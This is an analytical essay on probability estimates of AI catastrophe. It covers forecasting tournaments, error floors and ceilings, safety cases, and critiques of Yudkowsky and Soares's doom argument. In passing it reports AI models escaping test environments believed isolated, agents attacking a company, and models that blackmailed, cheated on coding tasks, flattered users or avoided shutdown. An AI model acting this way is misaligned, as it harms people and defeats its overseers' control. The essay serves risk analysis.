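In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants spent months trying to persuade one another. They were experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 at one in a million. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the paper's graph.

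Some prominent technologists have given lower estimates. In December 2023 the software engineer Grady Booch compared the probability of an AI catastrophe to that of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it below 0.01% in April 2024 and thought an asteroid was more likely to wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen put it at zero the same year. People usually quote all three estimates without a time span.

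In a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell's post *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), Vasco Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 10⁻⁷. He named no cause, so his figure for AI can't be higher than that. In September 2026 the pseudonymous founder of the speech website 15.ai put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, reasoning that humanity will always find ways to intervene.

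The Forecasting Research Institute's latest panel is less dismissive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. These are the panel's lowest published figures, and only the 2030 figure is very small. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a much higher estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic. He puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

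People's estimates of small probabilities can also depend on the wording of the question. When the tournament's organizers surveyed the general public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and one in 15 million in another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they gave and in whether they asked for percentages or odds. Experts may be harder to sway, but a person who has never needed to distinguish 10⁻⁴ from 10⁻⁷ probably doesn't have a belief that precise.

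### When the premise is the weak point

A judgement about AI has few steps, unlike the 30-step supernova argument for the safety of Brookhaven's collider. The chance that such a judgement is wrong is mostly the chance that a central premise is false, which can be much larger than the chance of an arithmetic mistake.

Take the superforecasters' one in a million for extinction by 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning behind it has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the chance of extinction is 1% if it is. Then

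P(X) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻³.

The floor is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the reported figure. The next table applies the same two assumptions to the other estimates, including one from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the concerned experts gave 20%.

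| Estimate | Reported probability | Reader's overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | 0 | 0.1% |
| Grilo, extinction from any cause in ten years | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction by 2030 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| LeCun (upper limit) | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Sceptics, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.21% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.44% |
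| Anyone who says 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI experts in 2022, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 2.8% |

The first three estimates differ enormously but lead to the same overall probability. An estimate of 1% stays the same because the assumed residual probability is also 1%. With a residual probability of 10%, the first three rows would rise to 1% and the estimate of 1% would rise to 1.9%. The correction therefore changes little for someone whose estimate is already 1% or more, unless they think a mistake in their reasoning would make catastrophe quite likely. The estimates cover different outcomes and time spans, so a careful reader would choose a separate residual probability for each.

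Grilo's figure shows how a premise can fail even when the arithmetic is right. He has explained elsewhere that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of 10⁻⁵ per decade. He lowers this for humans because they live all over the world and are less threatened by competition from other species and a changing climate, the usual causes of extinction. The record of mammals is a good guide to natural dangers, but it includes no species that built its own competitor, which is roughly what people who worry about AI expect humans to do. If the record is therefore irrelevant to AI, it supports neither a low estimate nor a high one.

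A person can also defend a low estimate of extinction risk by arguing that AI won't become powerful enough to threaten humanity, and that even a powerful system couldn't reach everyone. A team at the research organization RAND started from the second argument, supposing that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. The team then tried to describe in detail how AI could do it, as one member wrote in Scientific American. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be only 1%. But if AI proved far more capable than expected, beliefs about its limits would be more doubtful too. If the second argument is wrong in half the cases where the first is, the chance that both are wrong is 5%.

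### How often forecasts about AI fail

Several of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers, which provide some evidence on the first of those arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results on three language and mathematics benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

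If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in language models helped with all of them, so this looks more like one large misjudgement than four. It still shows that a group with excellent records elsewhere could be badly wrong about the speed of AI progress within three years. The same people were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate all technology.

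These results support an error probability of at least several per cent for arguments that depend on slow AI progress. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because doing well on a mathematics exam is very different from killing people. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

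### Chappell's argument and the missing number

Chappell thinks it is unreasonable to confidently dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe. He believes humanity will eventually develop artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because nothing in principle prevents it. He argues that nobody can be confident that this is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years. He also thinks nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions. When other philosophers dismiss the risk, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore a non-negligible risk.

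His argument has the same structure as the floor. The 1% corresponds to the chance that "no superintelligence soon" is wrong, and the doubt about survival corresponds to the residual probability, for which he gives no figure. A 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone would put the floor at one in a thousand, while a one-in-a-thousand chance would put it at one in 100,000. Lack of confidence in survival is compatible with either. Most of the disagreement should be about the step from "we can't be confident" to a risk worth urgent action.

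The AI researcher fergusq objected to the 1% instead. He argued that any given decade has a far smaller chance of producing superintelligence. In his view, today's language models are no evidence that this decade is special, because they lack abilities that general intelligence needs, such as working out what they don't know and learning it efficiently. He expects superintelligence to require something entirely different, which nobody has found. Chappell answered that even someone who expects progress to stall should consider the present one of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of advance in computer science, and so more likely than most decades to produce superintelligence.

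Another commenter, David Mathers, used the reasoning of Ord and colleagues without mentioning them. He wrote that people can misjudge arguments, so they should leave some probability that they have misjudged one that credible people accept. He also roughly calculated that a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century averages 2.5% a decade, and that cutting this fivefold for the coming decade still leaves 0.5%. He wasn't sure that 25% was right, and fergusq could fairly reply that the whole result depends on it.

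Yarrow Bouchard thought that Mathers set too low a bar for deferring to other people's beliefs. Bouchard agreed that non-experts should defer to climate scientists, but argued that the existence of many clever people who believe in alien visitors is no reason to adopt even a tenth of their confidence. Bouchard added that a 2% forecast of superintelligence within a decade is unfalsifiable, since a decade without superintelligence wouldn't refute it. That is true of a single forecast, but it is just as true of a forecast of 0.002%, Bouchard's own example of a sceptic's figure.

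Bouchard's warning matters most for the residual probability, which is the chance of catastrophe if the sceptics are wrong. The 20% that concerned experts gave may not be a good estimate of it. The sceptics could be wrong without their opponents being right, and people who study AI safety tend to have been worried before they started. Describing a disaster also doesn't justify giving it a high probability, as the example of the pencil that might destroy the world shows. A sceptic with a 0.12% estimate who allowed a 10% chance of error and used the 20% anyway would arrive at 2.1%.

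The 2026 panel is a better starting point because the same experts answered questions about different futures. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, which fergusq says won't happen. Someone who expects slow progress can use the rapid figures as an estimate of the probability of catastrophe if that expectation is wrong. The last column assumes a 10% chance of the rapid scenario and treats every other outcome as slow.

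| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | With a 10% chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.17% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |

Doubt about the pace of progress doubles the estimate for 2030 but raises the estimate for 2100 by less than half. It would have a much larger effect on the estimate of someone who thinks the slow-progress risk is one in a million. If they had the same doubt and used the panel's 10%, their estimate for 2100 would rise to 1%.

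These are opinions, and some of the panel's members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of the population. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) tries to start from evidence instead, by averaging the risks implied by dozens or even hundreds of comparisons with past events. Freitas Groff replaced every probability of 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value, so no comparison could make catastrophe impossible or certain. But he weighted the comparisons partly by intuition, so the average still depends on a judgement about which events resemble the arrival of powerful AI.

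### Whether unreliable numbers remove the floor

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all of these figures as a basis for policy. They argue that a government must be able to justify any forecast it uses to restrict people's freedom, and that a probability can be justified in only a few ways. Insurers use records of past accidents. Astronomers can count small asteroid impacts and use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so the probabilities rest on personal judgement and are, in their words, "feelings dressed up as numbers".

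A forecaster's record can't help either, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F, who always gives the true probability, and a forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. That assumes the two answer different questions, so that luck affects each score separately. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, about 1,000 of them on events with a true probability below 1%. Even that is far more than the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament.

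If a forecaster's track record can't show whether their estimate of 1% should have been one in a million, it can't confirm an estimate of one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the kind of people who choose to work on AI safety. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate.

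G also resembles a reader who misapplies the floor by refusing to give anything less than a fixed probability. Ord and colleagues describe a floor that varies from question to question. One of the essay's examples is an alien landing next year. If the argument against it were flawed, the chance of a landing would still be close to its tiny starting value.

So the unreliability objection prevents us from putting a number on the lower limit, but the limit still exists. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's remark that error often dominates low-probability risks and call it reasonable. They add that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues would agree, since both quantities have to come from a judgement outside the analysis. If that judgement is too unreliable to produce a figure, a reader can't say that the lower limit is one in a thousand,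 or that the overall risk is one in a million, because the second claim requires a lower limit no higher than one in a million.

Nobody can pin down the probability that remains, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice fits that situation fairly well. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high, and how the two could be confident that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk, given how little they think anyone can know. Both questions are fair. A government that checks its policies against only the low end of the range is in effect relying on a single estimate.

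Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which a single probability doesn't show. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth and were sure they could deflect it. The chance of extinction would be nearly zero, but only because they planned to act. The founder of 15.ai gave an estimate below 1% on the similar assumption that people will intervene. Dropping precautions because of such a figure would remove the assumption that made it low.

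AI risk analysts may not lack past cases for long. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the panel most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Such accidents would give analysts something like the record that reactor engineers have. They would be less informative about a catastrophe that starts differently, such as one in which a system deliberately evades control.

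### What "safe enough" claims

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. Industries such as nuclear power often put it on whoever wants to operate the machine, who must produce a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies at the forefront of AI should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

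The word "unacceptable" implies a limit, whether or not anyone states it. If a regulator sets the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe at t, the floor has to fit beneath it:

P(X|¬A) P(¬A) ≤ t.

Suppose t is one in a million a year, as in the American goal for large releases from reactors, and the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the safety case is wrong. To meet the limit, the chance of catastrophe if the case is wrong must be below 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A developer with no evidence about that chance has to treat it as 1, as in the conservative bound for safety software, and so can't meet any limit below 5%. Making the limit stricter therefore achieves little unless developers also find better evidence about whether the safety case is right, or about what happens if it is wrong.

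The public expects strict limits on risk. Axios remarks that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But engineers in those fields can support low figures with test flights, trials or operating records, and AI developers have nothing equivalent for a catastrophe. For this reason, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended in 2024 that companies set numerical limits on risk and use them to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous without further protection, but base their decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities. Companies then avoid comparing an unreliable estimate directly with a precise limit. However, the link between a capability and the harm it could cause is still uncertain, and the tests can't measure that uncertainty.

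In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped to repair the cosmic ray argument twenty years earlier, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligent system, as wartime physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Publishing such a calculation would at least reveal the assumptions behind a company's claim that its system is safe enough. But the wartime physicists had a theory of nuclear reactions, and no comparable theory predicts how a superintelligent system would behave. Tegmark also hoped that several companies would reach similar results and that their agreement would persuade governments to act. If the companies all started from the same assumptions, however, their agreement would be weak evidence that those assumptions were right.

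### Proofs inside a model of the world

David Dalrymple and a large group of researchers proposed a more ambitious safety argument in 2024. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world the AI system acts in, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. The result could be a strict guarantee or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

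Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁹. The proof covers only what happens in the model, so a reader should believe that

P(X) ≤ 10⁻⁹ + P(the model or specification is inadequate) × P(X | it is inadequate).

If there is a 1% chance that the model or specification is inadequate, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the second term is 10⁻⁴, or 100,000 times the first. Dalrymple and his colleagues knew that the model might be wrong and wanted it to represent its own uncertainty. Engineers can also compare its predictions with what happens and shut the system down when the two diverge. That would help if a mistake became apparent gradually, but not if it first appeared in the catastrophe.

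A proof may be more valuable for a narrow system. Proving that an AI controller keeps a chemical plant within its temperature limits requires a model of the plant, which engineers already have. A proof about an AI system that talks to millions of people and writes software would require a model of how people and other computers respond, and nobody knows how to build one that is accurate enough.

Even simple assumptions about a system's surroundings can be false. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had reached outside organizations' systems during tests in environments the companies had believed were isolated. A safety case that assumed isolation would have been unsound, even if the rest of its reasoning was careful.

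### Confidence in words and numbers

An assessor who accepts that a safety case might be wrong still has to decide how much to trust it. In 2025 Stephen Barrett and his colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that an AI model was not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed for other kinds of system, and found this difficult. The attempt still led them to improve the argument, much as risk assessments help reactor engineers find weak points.

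In a 2025 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic used words instead of a number, rating the risk as very low but not completely negligible. This is more honest than a figure like 10⁻⁹, which would imply a precision that nobody has. But a regulator can't compare the rating with a numerical limit, because "very low" may mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. If Anthropic were 95% confident in its argument, the remaining 5% doubt would be larger than either figure, so the company couldn't defend either one without a separate argument about what would happen if the first failed.

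That separate case gets harder to make as models improve. Suppose a developer tests two successive models in the same environment, which it assumes is isolated, and that assumption has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the first model is too weak to do much damage outside the environment, the chance of catastrophe given a failure of isolation might be one in a million, which puts the floor at 10⁻⁸. If the second model could do serious harm and that chance rises to one in a thousand, the floor becomes 10⁻⁵. The argument for isolation is just as reliable as before, but the lowest estimate of catastrophe it can support is a thousand times higher.

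## Very high estimates of AI catastrophe

Some people think that an AI catastrophe is almost certain. Doubt about their argument lowers the estimate, just as doubt about a sceptic's argument raises an estimate of one in a million. Suppose an analysis puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 99%, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that its argument is wrong and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

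P(X) = 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.812,

or about 81%. For a reader who thinks the argument is as likely to be wrong as right, the result is about 55%.

Lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from 99% to 81% raises the chance of survival from 1% to 19%, although the change is proportionally far smaller than the thousandfold corrections to very small estimates. This matters to anyone who has concluded that effort is hopeless. Almost all of the chance of survival comes from cases in which the argument is wrong, and in those cases people still face a 10% risk that they can try to reduce. Halving that risk would add one percentage point to the overall chance of survival (0.2 × 0.05), which equals the original analysis's entire estimate.

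### The ceiling

The reported probability can't be higher than 1. Putting 1 in its place gives an upper limit on the reader's probability:

P(X) ≤ P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A) = 1 − P(¬A) × [1 − P(X|¬A)].

The right-hand side is the ceiling, which is one minus the chance that the argument is wrong and the catastrophe does not happen. With an error probability of 20% and a residual probability of 10%, the ceiling is 82%, even if the reported chance that everyone will die is 100%. The table shows the reader's overall probability when the reported figure is 99%.

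| Chance that the argument is wrong | Residual probability 1% | Residual probability 10% | Residual probability 50% | Residual probability 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 20% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% | 90% |

The equation also shows what a very high estimate requires. To hold an overall probability of 99.5%, a person must think there is at most a 0.5% chance that the argument is wrong and humanity survives. If the residual probability, the chance of catastrophe when the argument is wrong, is 10%, the error probability has to be below 0.56%, or about one in 180. In Lamport's sample of mathematics papers, 13% had incorrect results. At that error rate, catastrophe would have to be at least 96% likely even if the argument failed.

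### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

The best-known argument that AI catastrophe is nearly certain is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky founded. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

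They argue that developers train an AI by adjusting it until it behaves as they want, and that many different motives could produce the same behaviour. In one of their examples, an AI trained to paint a barn red might end up caring about bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Which motive it has hardly matters while it is weak. A far more capable AI would find other ways to satisfy its motives, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution shaped them to reproduce. It would have a reason to remove people, because they could interfere with most of the goals it might have and they use resources it could use, and it would be able to remove them. Engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

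Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome can be predictable even when the details are not. In the book, they point out that it is easy to predict that a given lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody can predict the winning numbers. It is also easy to predict that ice in hot water will melt, but not the path each molecule will take.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms stresses that the book's thesis is about what will happen, not how confident a reader should be. Harms, who researches AI safety at MIRI and shares the authors' pessimism, thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading one short book is making a mistake. He says the authors' own confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any.

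*A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, begins with him telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. But later in the profile, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, he says "Stop making up these numbers" and compares people who trade them to people who trade astrological signs.

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records one of his reasons, that the probability of doom should depend on what people do. The book's title begins with "if" for the same reason. Its authors want an international ban, and Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes their statement that "the situation is not hopeless". Suppose they are right that the risk is 99% if someone builds a superintelligence, but there is a 30% chance that nobody does. The overall risk is then about 69%.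 Replacing the 99% with the 81% from the first example, which allows for doubt about their argument, lowers the overall risk to about 57%. If someone quotes only the 57%, readers can't tell whether that person is pessimistic about the technology but expects a ban, or is more optimistic about it but doesn't expect one.

### Multiplying the ways out

In January 2026 the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and put the chance that a misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He listed five ways humanity might escape and estimated the chance that each would work if the earlier ones had failed.

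| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance of catastrophe if no later way out exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The arithmetic is correct, because 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.026, or about one in 39. He considers this an insanely high risk and wants far more work on AI safety.

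By his method, a near-certain estimate of catastrophe requires each of the five ways of avoiding it to be almost sure to fail. If each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 59%. At 20% each, it is about one in three. For it to reach 99%, each would need a 99.8% chance of failing.

*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) describes a burglar who has a 90% chance of picking each of a safe's ten locks. The chance of opening the safe is about 35%, but people apparently tend to guess much higher. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds a similar chain of claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue at length that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that leads to our destruction, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer says they also rely on two equally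 important premises that they barely defend.

### How multiplication can mislead

The 35% figure for the safe is based on the assumption that opening one lock tells us nothing about whether the burglar can open the next. If half of all burglars can open any lock and the other half have an 80% chance with each, the average is still 90% per lock, but an unknown burglar has a 55% chance of opening all ten. A burglar who has already opened five is probably one who can open any lock.

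The forecaster Nate Silver appears to have overlooked this in August 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two. Yudkowsky used the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to warn against estimates of this kind.

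Harms thinks Adelstein's estimate has the same fault. Adelstein replies that he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed. But Harms points out that Adelstein's reasons for expecting researchers to find better methods include steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour they want. By that stage, ordinary training of this kind has already failed. The problem is then probably harder than people hoped, and an AI that resists every attempt to correct it may also be good at hiding its intentions. If, for these reasons, the chance that better methods work is 40% instead of 70%, and the chance of a successful shutdown is 30% instead of 60%, the estimate rises from 2.6% to 9%.

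A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Harms mentions people who use an obedient AI to kill everyone, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human power without any attack. Adelstein separately estimates about an 8% chance of catastrophes in which people misuse AI or humanity loses control in other ways, which brings his total to just over 10%. His 2.6% estimate is for a narrower claim than the one in the book's title, since building a superintelligence can lead to everyone's death even if it does exactly what its owner wants.

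The third problem is that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they split an event into enough stages and give each a moderate chance, they can make almost anything look unlikely. Harms shows that the same habit can also exaggerate a risk. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, a 99% chance of surviving any one year feels like a modest estimate, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the related mistake of listing many routes to an event and slightly overestimating each. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total risk of 9.6%, but someone who guesses 5% for each gets 40%.

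The author chooses the number of stages, so merging some of them is a useful check. Harms notes that Adelstein's two stages about making AI safe could be merged into a single stage with a 91% chance of success. Anyone who finds 91% too optimistic has a reason to revise one of the 70% figures.

Harms also accuses Adelstein of overconfidence for being surer than the average expert that things will go well. The gap is small if "average" means the median, since Adelstein's estimate is 2.6% and the median among AI experts in the 2022 tournament was 3% for extinction by 2100. The charge is stronger when Harms compares Adelstein with people whose judgement he respects, such as Toby Ord, who put the risk from AI at about 10%. The correction Adelstein would apply to the book also applies to his own estimate. If there is a 20% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and a 30% chance of catastrophe in that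 case, his estimate rises from 2.6% to about 8%.

### Mixing two estimates

A blogger called Liam Robins made this kind of correction in public. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he worked through eleven claims that would each prevent doom if true, and his own model gave a 42.22% chance of catastrophe. He trusts superforecasters more than himself, so he gave a weight of 60% to their median estimate, which was 0.88% by 2050:

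0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

This is Ord and colleagues' equation with an error probability of 60%. If Robins's model had given 99%, the same weights would have produced 40%.

A year earlier he had multiplied a model estimate of 37.5% by several discounts for possible bias and arrived at 3.38%. He now considers that method completely wrong. The floor shows one problem with it. Even a 10% chance that his model was right would contribute 3.75% by itself, so his old answer implied that the model had less than a 10% chance of being right.

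His new method also has a weakness. He would adopt the superforecasters' 0.88% if they were right, but his model could be wrong without the superforecasters being right, and he points out that they had badly underestimated AI progress. Their question also concerned an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, rather than extinction specifically. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, so the two decimal places mean very little.

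### An argument that nobody can test

The chance that the argument for doom is wrong depends partly on how well anyone can check it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can check it. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and published the essay on its website. A ban on advanced AI would threaten their business, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't refute them.

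The main complaint from Barnett and his co-authors is that Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions about superintelligence but no clear ones about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behavior by today's AI models as weak evidence, because developers train the models to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

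They also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution could change human behaviour only through genes, which hold very little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every connection in an AI model directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, which predicts an adult's values fairly well.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems, including AI models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. The essay replies that these are human failings, not signs of alien motives. That is a fair reply to the claim about alien motives, but it isn't very reassuring, because a superintelligence with human failings could also be dangerous.

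The essay is less consistent about whether the theory can be tested. It says the theory would most naturally predict that AI models plot to kill everyone, but that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that counts against the theory, then it is falsifiable. Harms answers that he doesn't expect such plots yet, because thoughts of taking over the world earn no reward in training and current models have little strategic awareness. He expects smaller signs first, such as an AI gaining resources or avoiding shutdown in a limited setting, and says these have already appeared. People can look for these signs now, although finding them wouldn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

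An untestable argument could still be right. The lack of tests raises the error probability in the equation, because nothing has had a chance to expose a mistake, but it doesn't show that the risk would be low if the argument were wrong. Yudkowsky told The New York Times that nothing in the last 25 years had invalidated his theories, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs. However, physicists have seen many rocks fall, while nobody has observed a superintelligence.

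The claim that engineers get only one try is easier to examine. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, so developers can find and fix problems along the way, as they did with earlier language models. Robins thinks events in 2026 support this. After incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, companies and governments began to respond, and he now expects dangers to emerge gradually. He still gives only a 30% chance that people could identify a rogue superintelligence and stop it in time. Warnings help only if fixes for today's systems also work on much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

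Past predictions of doom are another reason for doubt. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions the Y2K bug and Malthus's warnings about population. He adds that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but accepts that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

Robins no longer lowers his estimate for such failures. He says most people who predicted doom knew little about the subject, whereas leading AI researchers are warning about their own field, and the only comparable case he can think of is nuclear weapons. He also attributes the lack of correct predictions to survivor bias. That bias is real, but it doesn't explain why the nanotechnology forecast failed. The world did not come close to having such a technology by 2010, so the forecast failed because it was wrong about the technology, not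 because the world got lucky.

### If the argument for doom fails

Two readers who both give the argument a 20% chance of being wrong can still reach overall estimates of 81% and 95%, because one thinks the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong is 10% and the other thinks it is 80%. Much of the dispute about whether catastrophe is nearly certain is about this probability.

One answer is to return to the prior. People have survived every technology they have invented, so without a good argument to the contrary, they will probably survive this one. Pessimists reply that superintelligence would be the first invention able to outcompete its inventors, and that nobody has a sound argument that it would be safe. Harms similarly says that the story in which humans stay in power also rests on many assumptions, any of which could fail.

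The post *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that uncertainty doesn't cap estimates of catastrophe near 80%, because an estimate of 30% is already far from ignorance. A calculation with odds gives this some support. A reader who starts with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 430,000 to reach 30%, but only a further factor of 44 to get from there to 95%. Someone who has accepted the first step can't reject the second just because 95% sounds extreme.

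The post is right that no general rule forbids estimates above 80%. But a reader's estimate is limited by how likely they think the argument is to be right, and how likely they think catastrophe is if it is wrong. A reader may be at 30% because they give the argument about a 30% chance of being right and see little danger otherwise. More details of how catastrophe might happen will not move them to 95%. They would need a reason to trust the argument more, or a separate reason to expect catastrophe even if the argument is wrong.

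The lottery ticket analogy is meant to provide a reason of the second kind. If almost every possible outcome is fatal, a mistake about which one will occur hardly matters. But a lottery ticket almost always loses because every number is equally likely to be drawn, and developers don't choose an AI's goals by lottery. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most goals that could make an AI act friendly would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them. Barnett and colleagues answer that most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous either, yet most people who share cookies are generous. Counting possible goals supports a high residual probability only when combined with some evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

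The residual probability also depends on which premise is false. If training gives AI systems the goals their makers intended, people could still use them to kill on a huge scale, or slowly hand over control to them. If a superintelligence could not defeat humanity, extinction becomes much less likely, whatever the AI wants. Suppose the 20% chance of error is split equally between these two possibilities, with a 15% chance of catastrophe in the first case and 5% in the second. The average is the 10% used in the opening example. For a reader who doubts the premise about goals much more than the one about power, the average would be closer to 15%.
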